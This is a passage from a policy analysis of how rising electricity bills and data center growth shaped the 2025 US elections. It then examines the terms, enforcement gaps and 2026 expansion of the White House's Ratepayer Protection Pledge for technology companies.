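
Comparing Virginia with New Jersey gives another reason to doubt that electricity bills drove the swing. Harris won both states by about six points in 2024, and both then moved toward the Democrats by similar amounts, roughly seven points in New Jersey and nine in Virginia. Electricity prices had risen by nearly 21% in New Jersey and nearly 13% in Virginia, according to the Center for American Progress Action Fund. If bills had driven the swing, New Jersey should have moved further than Virginia. A national reaction against Trump, strengthened in Virginia by the federal cuts, fits both results better.

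Data centers may have decided at least one local race. John McAuliff, a Democrat who built his campaign for a northern Virginia seat around data centers, beat the Republican incumbent by 636 votes, according to *Elections set up national battleground over electricity* (Marshall, Stevenson and Behr, 2025). The margin was so small that either the issue or the statewide swing could easily have made the difference.

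### Georgia

Georgia's election came closest to a direct vote on electricity bills. Voters were filling two of the five seats on the Public Service Commission, which approves electricity rates, and both Republican incumbents had voted for increases. In New Jersey's governor's race, a vote for Sherrill could also have reflected views on taxes, schools or crime.

Georgia Power, the state's only investor-owned utility, had raised bills six times since 2023. The increases totaled 33%, or about $500 a year for the average household, according to *Georgia Elects Two New Public Service Commissioners* by PowerLines, a group that campaigns for changes in utility regulation. These figures are consistent with the typical monthly bill of just over $175 reported in *Georgia Democrats win big over GOP incumbents* (Amy, 2025). The increases paid for more expensive natural gas and for construction, including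 two nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle that had little to do with data centers.

The Democrats still made data centers a campaign issue. Peter Hubbard, one of their two candidates, complained that technology companies were getting "sweetheart deals" while residents paid much higher rates, as Goldman (2025) reported in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*. The Republicans pointed to a three-year freeze on base rates that the commission had approved in July. They also warned that Democrats would close gas plants and raise bills with environmental mandates. Environmental groups spent more than $3 million to help the challengers, and Governor Brian Kemp and other Republicans promised to spend millions to defeat them.

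The Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025) shows Alicia Johnson beating Tim Echols by 980,470 votes to 582,400, and Hubbard beating Fitz Johnson by 982,156 to 578,474. Each Democrat took almost 63% of the vote in a state that Trump had carried by about two points a year earlier. No Democrat had won a statewide race for state office in Georgia since 2006.

Republicans called the result a fluke. According to Axios' *2025 elections* (2025), a federal judge had delayed the elections for three years, so they fell in an odd-numbered year, when Atlanta and other cities with many Democrats were holding local elections. Turnout was 30% of the 2024 level.

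Turnout alone could have produced a Democratic landslide. If 38% of Harris's voters and only 22% of Trump's had voted again, the Democrats would have won about 62% of the vote. The same rates would have given them a narrow win in Columbia County, a suburb of Augusta that Trump had carried by 62% to 37%. The Democrats did win there in 2025. Atlanta's city elections cannot explain that result, but anger about electricity bills could, by keeping Republicans at home, bringing Democrats out or persuading people to switch.

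Anger at Trump could also explain the results, and in Georgia it is especially hard to separate from anger over electricity prices. Republicans controlled both the Public Service Commission and the White House, so a voter upset about either could respond by voting Democratic. In New Jersey, where Democrats ran the state, anger over prices was a reason to vote Republican, while anger at Trump was a reason to vote Democratic. The networks' exit poll did not cover Georgia, so there are no comparable figures on voters' reasons there.

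Georgia's swing of about 27 points, roughly three times Virginia's, is the best evidence that electricity bills mattered. Echols, who had served since 2011, credited the Democrats with "focusing everything on that power bill". Some voters were protesting more generally. One woman who voted to express her discontent bought her electricity from a cooperative, but told Amy she had heard "a lot of bad things about Georgia Power".

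The new commissioners could not do much immediately, because Republicans kept a three-to-two majority. Hubbard also had to run again in 2026.

### What voters thought by February 2026

Voters of both parties had noticed higher bills. In an October 2025 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, 36% of adults called electricity bills a "major" source of stress. Lot Sixteen and Mercury Analytics conducted a survey that Patteson and Merino published the day after Trump's address. In it, Democrats (65%) and independents (66%) were only slightly more likely than Republicans to have seen recent increases. In New Jersey, a Rutgers University researcher found that income, education and race had far more effect than party on whether people struggled to pay for necessities.

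People agreed less about the cause. In the Lot Sixteen survey, they attributed 45% of the increases to outside factors such as inflation, weather, and state or federal policies, and about 15% to their local utility. The first category is too broad to show which politicians people blamed, since it could include a Republican who blamed Biden, a Democrat who blamed Trump and someone who blamed the weather. But the results suggest that data centers were not yet most people's main explanation for their own bills.

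Opposition to data centers was growing. In August 2025, an Embold Research survey for the news site Heatmap found that 43% of people would support a data center near where they lived and 42% would oppose one, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. By February 2026, 51% were opposed. Heatmap had not changed the question's wording, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), so the shift was probably real.

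Upswing's survey gave voters in New Jersey and Virginia a more loaded choice. They could support data centers for bringing good jobs, innovation and a stronger economy, or oppose them for making "billionaire tech CEOs richer at our expense" and causing utility costs to "skyrocket". New Jersey voters chose support by 52% to 47%, while Virginians chose opposition by the same margin. Since only 43% of the New Jersey sample had voted for Ciattarelli, at least some of Sherrill's voters must have chosen support. Each answer combined several reasons, so the results don't show how much electricity prices mattered.

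In a November 2025 Harvard survey, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. The expected effect on quality of life shaped their support more than any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. A promise about bills would therefore address only part of the objection. Opinion was also still unsettled. *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) reported in December that most people were barely paying attention to data centers.

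### How the parties responded

Within a day of the election losses, Trump wrote on social media that affordability was "a Republican Stronghold". Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican running for governor of Ohio, said "We got our asses handed to us" and put electricity costs first on his list of what the party should address in 2026, according to Marshall and colleagues.

Goldman reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and a few other Republicans had already raised concerns about the unchecked spread of data centers and their possible effect on electricity rates. This put them closer to Spanberger than to the White House, which was promoting data centers.

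Democrats were divided too. Governors who complained about PJM's prices also wanted the jobs and tax revenue that data centers bring. Shapiro demanded that PJM hold prices down while trying to make Pennsylvania a center of AI development. Democrats in Congress had less to lose by attacking the companies. In December 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the heads of leading technology companies, accusing them of "passing on the costs" of their data centers to ordinary Americans. The senators cited an estimate that data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise electricity bills by 8% nationally by 2030, and by up to 25% in states such as Virginia.

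*Data Centers Make Easy Targets For Rising Energy Bills* (Rinehart, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, traced the 25% figure to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. A separate study for Virginia's legislature found a similar increase if companies could build data centers as fast as they liked, but only 7% with more realistic limits on construction. The study also found that existing rates charged data centers appropriately for the costs they caused.

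Rinehart was right that the senators had chosen the most alarming number. But the Virginia study's finding about fair charges does not rule out higher bills for other customers, because a data center can pay its own costs and still raise PJM's capacity price for everyone else. The study also came out in December 2024, before the higher capacity price reached customers.

By mid-January 2026, Trump was also saying that technology companies must "pay their own way", a demand close to the one Spanberger had campaigned on. Microsoft quickly promised not to seek property tax breaks or let its data centers push up electricity rates.

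## The pledge the companies signed

Seven technology companies signed the pledge on March 4, 2026. It covered more than Trump had described to Congress eight days earlier, but its terms were looser. It added commitments on backup power, power lines and payment for unused electricity, yet a company could fulfill the pledge without building a power plant. Much of it repeated promises the companies had already made individually, starting with Microsoft's in January.

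### Promises made before the pledge

On January 12, Trump wrote on social media that he never wanted Americans to pay higher bills "because of Data Centers", according to E&E News' *Trump wants data centers to pay for power*. He added that his administration had been talking to Microsoft, which would make "major changes". Bloomberg's *Trump Says Tech Giants Must Bear Cost of Data Center Electricity* (2026) noted that he did not specify the changes.

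Microsoft published the details the next day in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), promising to ask utilities and commissions to "set our rates high enough" to cover the cost of its data centers' electricity, including new infrastructure. Large customers usually ask for lower rates. Brad Smith, the company's president, said that because technology companies are so profitable, expecting the public to pay was "both unfair and politically unrealistic" (quoted in Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers*).

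Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes other companies' plans. Since early 2025, Google had used a standard arrangement in which it signed a long-term contract, guaranteed minimum payments and put up collateral. Amazon had taken part in rate proceedings in five states. In Indiana, regulators approved an agreement between Amazon and a local utility that was supposed to save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years.

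OpenAI promised on January 20 that the data centers of Stargate, its joint venture with Oracle and others, would not raise local electricity prices. In Wisconsin, OpenAI's partners were developing solar power and batteries for the site. In Michigan, the project would draw on the utility DTE's existing power plants and pay for additional batteries.

Anthropic went furthest. On February 11, it promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and to bring new generation onto the grid to match their electricity use. Until that generation was running, it would also cover any price increases its demand caused. It admitted it had not yet worked out how to do this where it rents space in other companies' data centers. Anthropic did not sign the White House pledge. According to Power Magazine, the government had reportedly excluded it from federal AI contracts after it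 refused the Department of War's terms for using its models on classified networks.

### The signing

Executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI came to the White House on March 4 with construction workers, members of Congress and FERC's commissioners. Trump signed a proclamation, and each company's representative signed a copy of the pledge. Trump summarized the idea as "Build your own power plant" and said it was "sort of my idea", according to the transcript published by Senate Democrats.

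Trump said the companies "need some PR help". He noted that some communities had rejected data centers over electricity prices and predicted that they would now do "just the opposite". Critics quoted the remark about PR as proof that the pledge was a publicity exercise. But publicity about electricity prices would not address most of the opposition to data centers. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers. Half of those opponents mentioned the effect on resources, and only 15% mentioned energy costs.

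Trump also gave a reason for the companies to sign that had little to do with households. He said the choice "was not about cost", because nobody could double the old grid's capacity within months or years, and the companies "couldn't build" without their own power.

The executives mostly described work already under way. Ruth Porat of Google said the company had contracted for more than 7.8 gigawatts of new generation and capacity in Texas. Dina Powell McCormick of Meta said its Louisiana project would save the state's customers an estimated $650 million over 15 years. Gwynne Shotwell, representing xAI, made what sounded like a new commitment. She said the company would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main supply for its supercomputer on the Tennessee-Mississippi border and do the same for every additional data center.

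### From the speech to the signed text

| | Trump's address, February 24 | Text signed on March 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Companies "can build their own power plants" | Companies will "build, bring, or buy" new supply |
| Power lines | Not mentioned | Companies pay for all new upgrades their data centers require |
| Unused power | Not mentioned | Companies pay whether they use it or not |
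| Local jobs | Not mentioned | Companies hire and train local people |
| Backup power | Not mentioned | Companies share it in shortages "whenever possible" |
| Household prices | Nobody's will rise, and many will fall | Protection from "price hikes", and lower costs "in the long term" |

**New supply.** The text published by the White House doesn't define the three verbs, but "buy" plainly allows a company to contract for the output of someone else's plant. Most of the companies will take power from the grid, although Trump told the signing ceremony that they were "not going to be taking from the grid". Even a data center with its own plant generally needs a deal with a utility for the times when the plant isn't working, Ari Peskoe of Harvard told Inside Climate News in *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*.

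The text is stricter than the speech in requiring that the power come from "new or otherwise additive" plants. Microsoft's contract with the former Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is reopening, would probably qualify. Amazon's deal with the Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania, is harder to fit because that plant was already running. *State utility laws are the primary barrier*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls agreeing to this requirement an "overcompromise", since electricity law normally lets any customer buy from old or new plants. But the requirement is also the part of the pledge most likely to help households, because a contract with an existing plant takes power away from other buyers.

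The text applies this commitment to companies' "new energy demands", but in its introduction Trump calls on them to supply "all of the energy" for their data centers. It isn't clear, then, whether the commitment covers data centers already running or under construction. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins suggested in Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug* that the pledge could be meant to put customers back where they would have been without the data center boom, or could exempt existing data centers altogether, "with plenty of options in between".

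The companies also pledged to add capacity for the general public "where possible". This is the closest the pledge comes to a way of cutting prices, but a company does not have to add any capacity if it finds that impossible.

**Delivery upgrades.** The companies will pay for all new lines and equipment "required to service their data centers". Assigning the cost is simple for a substation that serves one building, but much harder for a high-voltage line that thousands or millions of customers use. Suppose a utility was going to replace an old line for $100 million, but builds a bigger one for $160 million because a new data center will use half of it. The company's share could be $60 million (the extra cost), $80 million (its share of the use) or $160 million (the whole line, since the utility would not have built the bigger one without the data center). Other customers pay whatever is left.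 R Street notes that about two decades ago FERC stopped charging the cost of large projects to whoever made them necessary, and that it now asks only that charges be "roughly commensurate" with benefits.

**Payment for unused power.** Companies will "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and states, and will pay for the power and infrastructure built for their data centers even if they use less than planned. This may be the most valuable of the five commitments for households, but it also depends the most on the terms of each contract.

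**Local jobs.** The companies pledged to hire locally and set up training programs, neither of which affects electricity bills. The text contains no numbers, but Google promised at the signing to train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 apprentices across the country, and Meta announced a four-week course for fiber technicians in Ohio.

**Backup power.** Data centers keep generators, usually diesel, in case the grid fails. If a 100 MW data center switches to its own generators during a heat wave, the grid has 100 MW more for everyone else without a new power plant. But a grid operator can plan around this only if the company commits to it in advance, and "whenever possible" is not such a commitment. Running diesel generators more often would also worsen noise and air pollution nearby, and the pledge has no environmental terms.

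### What the proclamation does

Presidential proclamations can have legal force when they use a power that Congress has granted, as many tariff proclamations do. Proclamation 11014, which Trump signed on March 4, cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" in general and does not rely on any such grant. Its operative part, published by the White House, has two sentences. The first declares that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States". The second records that seven companies have accepted the pledge's terms. Neither sentence orders a federal agency to act or gives a household grounds for a complaint.

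The proclamation's introduction is stronger than the text the companies signed. In the introduction, the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs "will not increase household electricity costs". The signed text commits them to "protect American consumers from price hikes" and does not use the word "guarantee". A company accused of breaking the guarantee could fairly reply that Trump made it on the company's behalf.

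Neither document defines the "full cost" that companies are to pay, so all three answers in the example of the power line would be defensible. There is also no agreed baseline for what bills would have been without the data centers. If a household's monthly bill rises from $150 to $165, somebody has to decide how much of the $15 is due to a data center and how much to gas prices or old transformers. Companies don't have to report what they have built or paid, and they face no penalty if they fall short. Power Magazine found no provision for independent audits. Companies can withdraw at any time, according to Inside Climate News.

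Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the ceremony that by signing, the companies were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people". Although the president can at least call an executive, the public would need to know what a company owed and whether it had paid before holding it accountable.

### Why state commissions decide

A regulated utility can charge a data center only the rates its state commission has approved, so a company can pay a separate, higher rate only if the state has one. Ann Rendahl, president of the national association of utility commissioners, thanked Trump for his efforts but told Power Magazine that states and their commissions are responsible for setting rates and contract terms that prevent cost shifting. Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Intelligence, said commissions could write the pledge's terms into their rates,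 but "nothing in the pledge requires them to".

By November 2025, a database kept by two energy organizations already listed 66 large-load tariffs and service rules across 34 states, and commissions had approved 36 of them. That month, Virginia's commission created a separate class for customers needing at least 25 MW, with the 14-year contracts and minimum payments that Dominion had proposed. Ohio now requires large users to reimburse the utility for everything it builds for them. Texas makes data centers pay connection costs up front but rejected a requirement for separate rates, and a Georgia bill to keep data center costs off other customers' bills failed in 2026, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. A company that signs the pledge can therefore face quite different obligations from state to state.

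State law also limits how data centers can "buy" power. Where a utility has a monopoly, they usually have to go through it rather than contract directly with an independent power plant. R Street argues that this puts other customers at risk even under a well-designed tariff, because lenders charge the whole utility more if a data center deal goes wrong. It wants states to let businesses choose their suppliers. Households would then not pay for an abandoned power plant, but they would still be exposed to a rise in the market price. Maryland and Pennsylvania, where most utilities own no power plants, had the country's largest increases in residential rates in the year to October 2025, at 18.4% and 17.5%, according to figures in Power Magazine.

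### What happens if the data center leaves

The third commitment deals with the risk that a utility builds for a customer that later leaves. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a power plant for a data center and plans to recover the money at $50 million a year over 20 years. If the data center closes after five years, it will have paid $250 million, and the utility will still have $750 million to recover.

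Other customers would then owe $50 million a year for the next 15 years. For a utility with a million customers, that is $50 each per year. The utility also earns a return on what it has not yet recovered. At 7%, that return would add $52.5 million in the first year, roughly doubling the charge.

How much of this the pledge prevents depends on the contract:

| Contract | Paid by the company | Left for others |
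|---|---|---|
| Pays only while operating | $250 million | $750 million |
| 14 years, with a 60% minimum after closing | $520 million | $480 million |
| 20 years, paid in full | $1 billion | nothing |

The middle row applies Virginia's minimum for generation. The company pays in full for five years, then $30 million a year for nine years. Virginia also requires collateral, which matters because a bankrupt company could not make these payments. The loss would be smaller if other customers needed the plant's power, as they might in a region with a shortage.

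Because the pledge sets no minimum term, all three contracts could satisfy a loose reading of a promise to pay "whether they use the electricity or not". Even the first could qualify if the company kept paying in full during months when its data center sat partly idle. The risk is not remote, since the research firm Sightline Climate estimates that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 may never materialize, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. In South Carolina, where the governor later signed the pledge, a bill would require payments for at least 20 years. It had not become law as of August 5, according to AARP's *What Gov. McMaster’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Could Mean for Your Electric Bill*.

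### A bill paid in full and a higher price for everyone

A company can keep all these promises about its own costs and still raise other people's bills, because its demand pushes up the price in PJM's capacity auction. This has happened around Chicago, which is on PJM's grid. In June 2025, the price of default power supply there rose by about 3 cents, to roughly 10 cents per kWh, mainly because of the capacity auction. *Ratepayer protection reality part 1*, published by RAP, which advises energy regulators, puts the extra cost for most households at $100 to $200 a year. It predicts that the companies will have "a difficult time" meeting the guarantee in the proclamation, though it also attributes the price to PJM's slow approvals and rule changes.

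The first commitment could solve this problem if the new supply arrived with the new demand. But a data center often takes less time to build than a gas plant, because of the wait for turbines. If a data center opens in 2028 and its power plant in 2031, other customers pay the higher price for three years. Anthropic had promised to cover this gap. The joint pledge doesn't specifically promise that, although its general promise to protect consumers from "price hikes" is broad enough to cover it.

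A willing company would also have trouble paying, because PJM cannot bill a data center directly. The company would need a separate arrangement, such as a credit that its utility passed on to households, and someone would have to calculate the amount.

### How much was new

Before the signing, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen dismissed such pledges as "both non-binding and not new", according to Axios' *Tech ratepayer pledge may be more bark than bite* (2026). The companies partly agreed that the commitments were not new. Google's head of data center energy said its signature affirmed a "long-held commitment". The Clean Energy Buyers Association, whose members include several of the signatories, called the pledge a historic step but noted that the companies had been contributing to grid costs for years (CEBA's *A Pledge for Power*). The companies had also wanted more electricity all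 along, and Ma and Tang's *Trump says he’ll make tech firms pay for power. They’d love to* (2026) reported in January that the companies were trying to get it from every source they could find.

Brian Janous, who used to run Microsoft's energy operations, called the promises "meaningless because data centers have been paying their own way from day one", which he considered "ratemaking 101". Commissions do try to charge each class of customers for the costs it causes, but if they always succeeded, Microsoft would not have needed to ask for rates "high enough" to cover its costs. Peskoe told Inside Climate News that utilities were not charging data centers the full cost of upgrades because the utilities wanted to attract them and profit from the boom.

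The restriction to new or "additive" supply seems to go beyond what most of the companies had promised before. The pledge also seems to go further because seven competitors signed the same text, which makes it harder for any one of them to argue in a rate case that such terms are unreasonable. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, thought the initiative could influence state regulators even without "regulatory teeth."

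### Objections and replies

Lena Moffitt of Evergreen Action, an environmental group, objected that customers cannot verify whether companies keep their promises. Jill Tauber of Earthjustice wanted laws and regulations instead of a signed pledge (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices*). Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club called the pledge "a pinky promise, nothing more" and complained that it did not favor clean energy. Grist found in April that the White House had set up no oversight.

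The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said the pledge would help ensure that data centers pay their fair share. Peskoe was not surprised, since utilities want to stay on good terms with Trump. Josh Levi of the Data Center Coalition repeated that his members were committed to "paying our full energy costs" and would work with regulators to keep those costs away from other customers. OpenAI's Brad Lightcap told Fox News that AI infrastructure "should benefit the communities that make it possible". These statements support the principle, which few of the critics dispute, but do not settle how compliance would be verified.

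The White House eventually answered the objection about enforcement on its page about the pledge, *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*. It acknowledges doubts that the pledge could work when state regulators, buyers and sellers determine power prices, and replies that the pledge now has commitments "from every one of them". This claim became possible only after July, and it is not quite right because governors signed but the page does not list any state utility commission.

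Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center thought even a better text would not have been enough, because hundreds of state and local officials decide on sites, power and costs. Her argument also partly supports the administration, because if no single federal document could be enough, a pledge that pushes all those officials in the same direction may be worth having.

### The July expansion

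On July 23, Trump announced about 200 more signatories at Environmental Protection Agency headquarters. They included 23 governors and at least 187 companies, among them 55 utilities and 27 data center developers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026). Most of the other companies were presumably rural electric cooperatives, which make up much of the White House's list. The total is somewhat inflated because the list counts American Electric Power and seven of its subsidiaries separately.

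All the governors who signed were Republicans. The only Republican governors who did not sign were Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont, according to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026). DeSantis had already signed a state law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, according to Guillén's *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (2026). The signers did not include the governors of Virginia, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, three of the states where the argument over data centers and electricity bills was fiercest.

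The five commitments stayed the same. The governors signed an addendum, published by the White House, promising to implement the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". Governors often have limited power to do so. In South Carolina, for example, the Public Service Commission approves the rates of investor-owned utilities, so Governor Henry McMaster cannot change those rates by signing the addendum.

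Adding utilities to the pledge made more difference. SAFE, an energy security group, argued that protection for customers "only works if the parties who shape the ratemaking process are committed to it". Investor-owned utilities can propose large-load tariffs to their commissions, and the boards of cooperatives and public utilities can mostly adopt them by vote. But many of the cooperatives serve rural areas that may not have a large data center yet.

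According to the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), the pledge now applies to 80% of the electricity delivered to American households and companies and protects 263 million people. The 80% figure describes the reach of the organizations that signed, not the share of any bill that data centers pay or the share of customers with new protection in their rates. A utility that delivers 10 billion kWh a year adds all of it to the total on the day it signs, even if it has no data centers and changes nothing. States Newsroom mistakenly reported that the initiative would "supply" 80% of the country's power.

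The figure of 263 million people comes with the condition "when a data center is built nearby". But on PJM's grid, a data center several states away can raise a household's electricity bill, whether or not the household's own utility has signed.

Trump promised again that bills would "actually come down", because the companies would have "a lot of electricity left over". He also told the executives and governors to persuade their communities to accept data centers. "You can’t fight it," he said. "You have to go with it."

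### Evidence that companies are complying

In July, the White House listed seven examples of "real relief," including $1.4 billion for customers in Indiana over 15 years, about $2 billion in benefits in Mississippi and savings of more than $100 a year for typical households in Georgia. But all the agreements on the list between utilities and technology companies predated the pledge, according to Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising*. Georgia Power, for instance, froze its base rates in July 2025, eight months before the signing. The deals are evidence that data centers can be made to contribute more, but not that the pledge caused them to.

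A 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, is the closest example to what Trump described to Congress. Its developer, Crusoe, is powering it entirely with its own gas plant and batteries. The Michigan example fits less well because it includes the Oracle project, which was supposed to draw on DTE's existing plants, and it is debatable whether added batteries make that supply "additive." DTE promised not to seek another rate increase until at least 2028 if the Google and Oracle data centers come online, but it had also asked for a $500 million increase in 2026.

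Several utilities said the pledge described what they already did. Indiana Michigan Power said it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking", and the head of PPL pointed to the "enforceable tariffs" his company already had, in statements collected in the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026). By the time of the expansion, utilities had asked regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases in 2026. Much of what utilities spend goes to storms, fuel and old equipment, so these requests don't prove that anyone broke the pledge.

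Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the consumer group the Utility Reform Network, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the "same tech companies" that signed the pledge were opposing California bills that would "force them to deliver on their promises". A company can object to a badly drafted bill and still intend to pay its costs. But the pledge relies on states to make its promises enforceable, so opposition to state legislation weakens it more than it would weaken a federal law.

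Compliance is hard to judge, as Meta's project in Louisiana shows. In March, Meta estimated that the project would save customers $650 million over 15 years. In July, Governor Jeff Landry put the savings at $2.6 billion, and the utility Entergy has claimed nearly $3 billion over 20 years. These estimates may count different things, but without an agreed baseline no one can say which is right.

Landry signed the pledge, but he and other state officials have raised concerns about Entergy's plan to buy an aging gas plant in Texas. A consultant to the state's Public Service Commission concluded that the plant would mainly serve Meta's data center and raise other customers' rates. Entergy and Meta deny this and say the plant is for general growth in demand. If the consultant is right, households would be paying for a data center's power even though the company, the utility and the governor all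 signed the pledge. The commission, which did not sign, has the authority to decide on the purchase.

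## The AI Action Plan and power plants for data centers

Trump urged technology companies to build their own power plants more than a year before he told Congress they had an obligation to do so. In January 2025, he presented the idea as a favor that would let them open data centers sooner and help the United States compete with China. The promise to protect households became prominent later, as electricity bills turned into a political problem.

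### What the Action Plan asked for

The administration's fullest statement of its AI goals is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025. In it, the White House argued that AI "challenges America to build vastly greater energy generation than we have today". According to the plan's text in AGORA's database of AI policies, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AI dominance depends on reversing a long stagnation in American energy capacity, during which China rapidly built out its grid. The White House dated that stagnation to the 1970s, which is an exaggeration. Developers added more generating capacity in 2002 than in any year since, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

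Many of the plan's energy proposals concern permits. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it, which can take years. The White House wanted to exempt from detailed study data center work that normally has little environmental effect, and to open FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal reviews of large projects, to all eligible data centers and their power plants. It also wanted agencies to explore a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that developers could use without notifying the government before they build. Agencies would loosen rules under the Clean Air Act and offer federal land for data centers and the plants that supply them.

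The plan recommends using backup generators at peak demand and preventing existing power plants from closing early. Utilities would carry more power on their existing lines, and large users might cut their consumption when the grid is strained. The plan would give priority for new connections to "dispatchable" sources such as gas, nuclear and geothermal plants, which operators can turn up on demand.

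The AI Action Plan makes recommendations to federal agencies, which control only some of the approvals a developer needs. State and local agencies issue most air permits, and local governments usually decide whether a data center can go on a particular site. The plan calls for affordable power, but its energy proposals do not specify who should pay for the new plants and lines. The administration addressed that question seven months later with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

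### The energy emergency

Trump had declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14156* (2025) cites both high energy prices, especially for people on low and fixed incomes, and the energy needs of "the next generation of technology" as reasons. The administration was therefore already pairing lower prices with energy for new technology, although the order does not name AI or data centers.

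The order directs agencies to use any lawful emergency powers to speed up energy projects, including through faster water permits and endangered species reviews. Its definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals. It omits wind and solar, which make up most of the country's planned new generation, so their developers cannot count on the same help.

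Trump extended the emergency on January 12, 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless he renews it (Federal Register, 2026). In Public Citizen's *Trump’s Set to Use Emergency Powers*, the consumer group's Tyson Slocum called it a "fake emergency" meant to justify coal and gas plants for AI.

### From a right to an obligation

Three days after declaring the emergency, Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos by video how he meant to use it. He wanted developers to build a power plant "right next to your plant", which he called "largely my idea", Utility Dive reported. "They don't have to worry about a utility," he said, according to Data Center Dynamics. He called the grid old and unreliable, and said developers could burn "anything they want", with coal as a backup in case a gas pipeline exploded (Argus Media). He said emergency declarations would let them start building "almost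 immediately".

When Trump launched the Action Plan in July 2025, he promised that "every company will be given the right to build their own power plant" and that the country would add at least as much electric capacity as China, according to PBS. By February 2026, this "right" had become an "obligation" for companies to provide for their own power needs. The change made little practical difference to a company that wanted a power plant anyway, but it made the plant sound to households like a concession that Trump had won from the industry.

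On January 21, 2026, between those two speeches, he returned to Davos and told technology executives, "You have a lot of money. You can build your own electric generating plants." Fortune (2026) reported that he offered to approve nuclear plants in three weeks.

At the signing of the pledge on March 4, Trump recalled that companies had thought his offer "too good to be true", according to the transcript from Senate Democrats. He said approvals that used to take 20 years would now take two to four weeks, with two weeks for gas and perhaps an extra week for nuclear. The nuclear timeline is very hard to believe, since his executive order of May 2025 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor. A fast permit can help gas plants, but developers still have to wait for the turbines.

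Wright said at the same event that Trump gave him two clear instructions in his first week as energy secretary: the country had to lead in AI, and government had to stop getting in the way. Neither instruction was to lower household bills, which suggests that AI leadership came first. But Wright insisted that leading in AI and stopping the rise in electricity prices were "not in contradiction", because companies rich enough to build AI could also build the power for it. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who was running for election that year, made the political case for the pledge, saying that people in Ohio wanted America to win but were worried about energy prices, and that the pledge "solves the problem".

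The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* also opens with the need to build data centers in the United States before turning to protecting households. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, lists the Action Plan among Trump's achievements on affordability and describes it as a way to remove "energy bottlenecks to AI supremacy".

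By building a new power plant for its data center, a company can avoid waiting for a utility and keep the cost off its neighbors' bills. This works if the plant opens on the same day as the data center, the company covers the whole cost, and the data center never uses the grid. The plant won't achieve both aims if it opens late, breaks down, or uses equipment and fuel that other people also need.

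### Faster connections to the grid

Most data centers will still connect to the grid, and the administration has tried to speed that up too. On October 23, 2025, Wright directed FERC to consider new rules for users that need more than 20 MW. Data centers willing to cut their use during shortages might get a connection study within 60 days, according to FERC. Large users might also pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, but FERC asked whether they should get that money back over time as credits. If so, other customers could end up paying for the upgrades.

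On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large electricity users or change them. The orders cover cost shifting, connection studies, power plants built beside data centers and service for users who can cut their demand (FERC). Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that the orders fell short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". The orders did not change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

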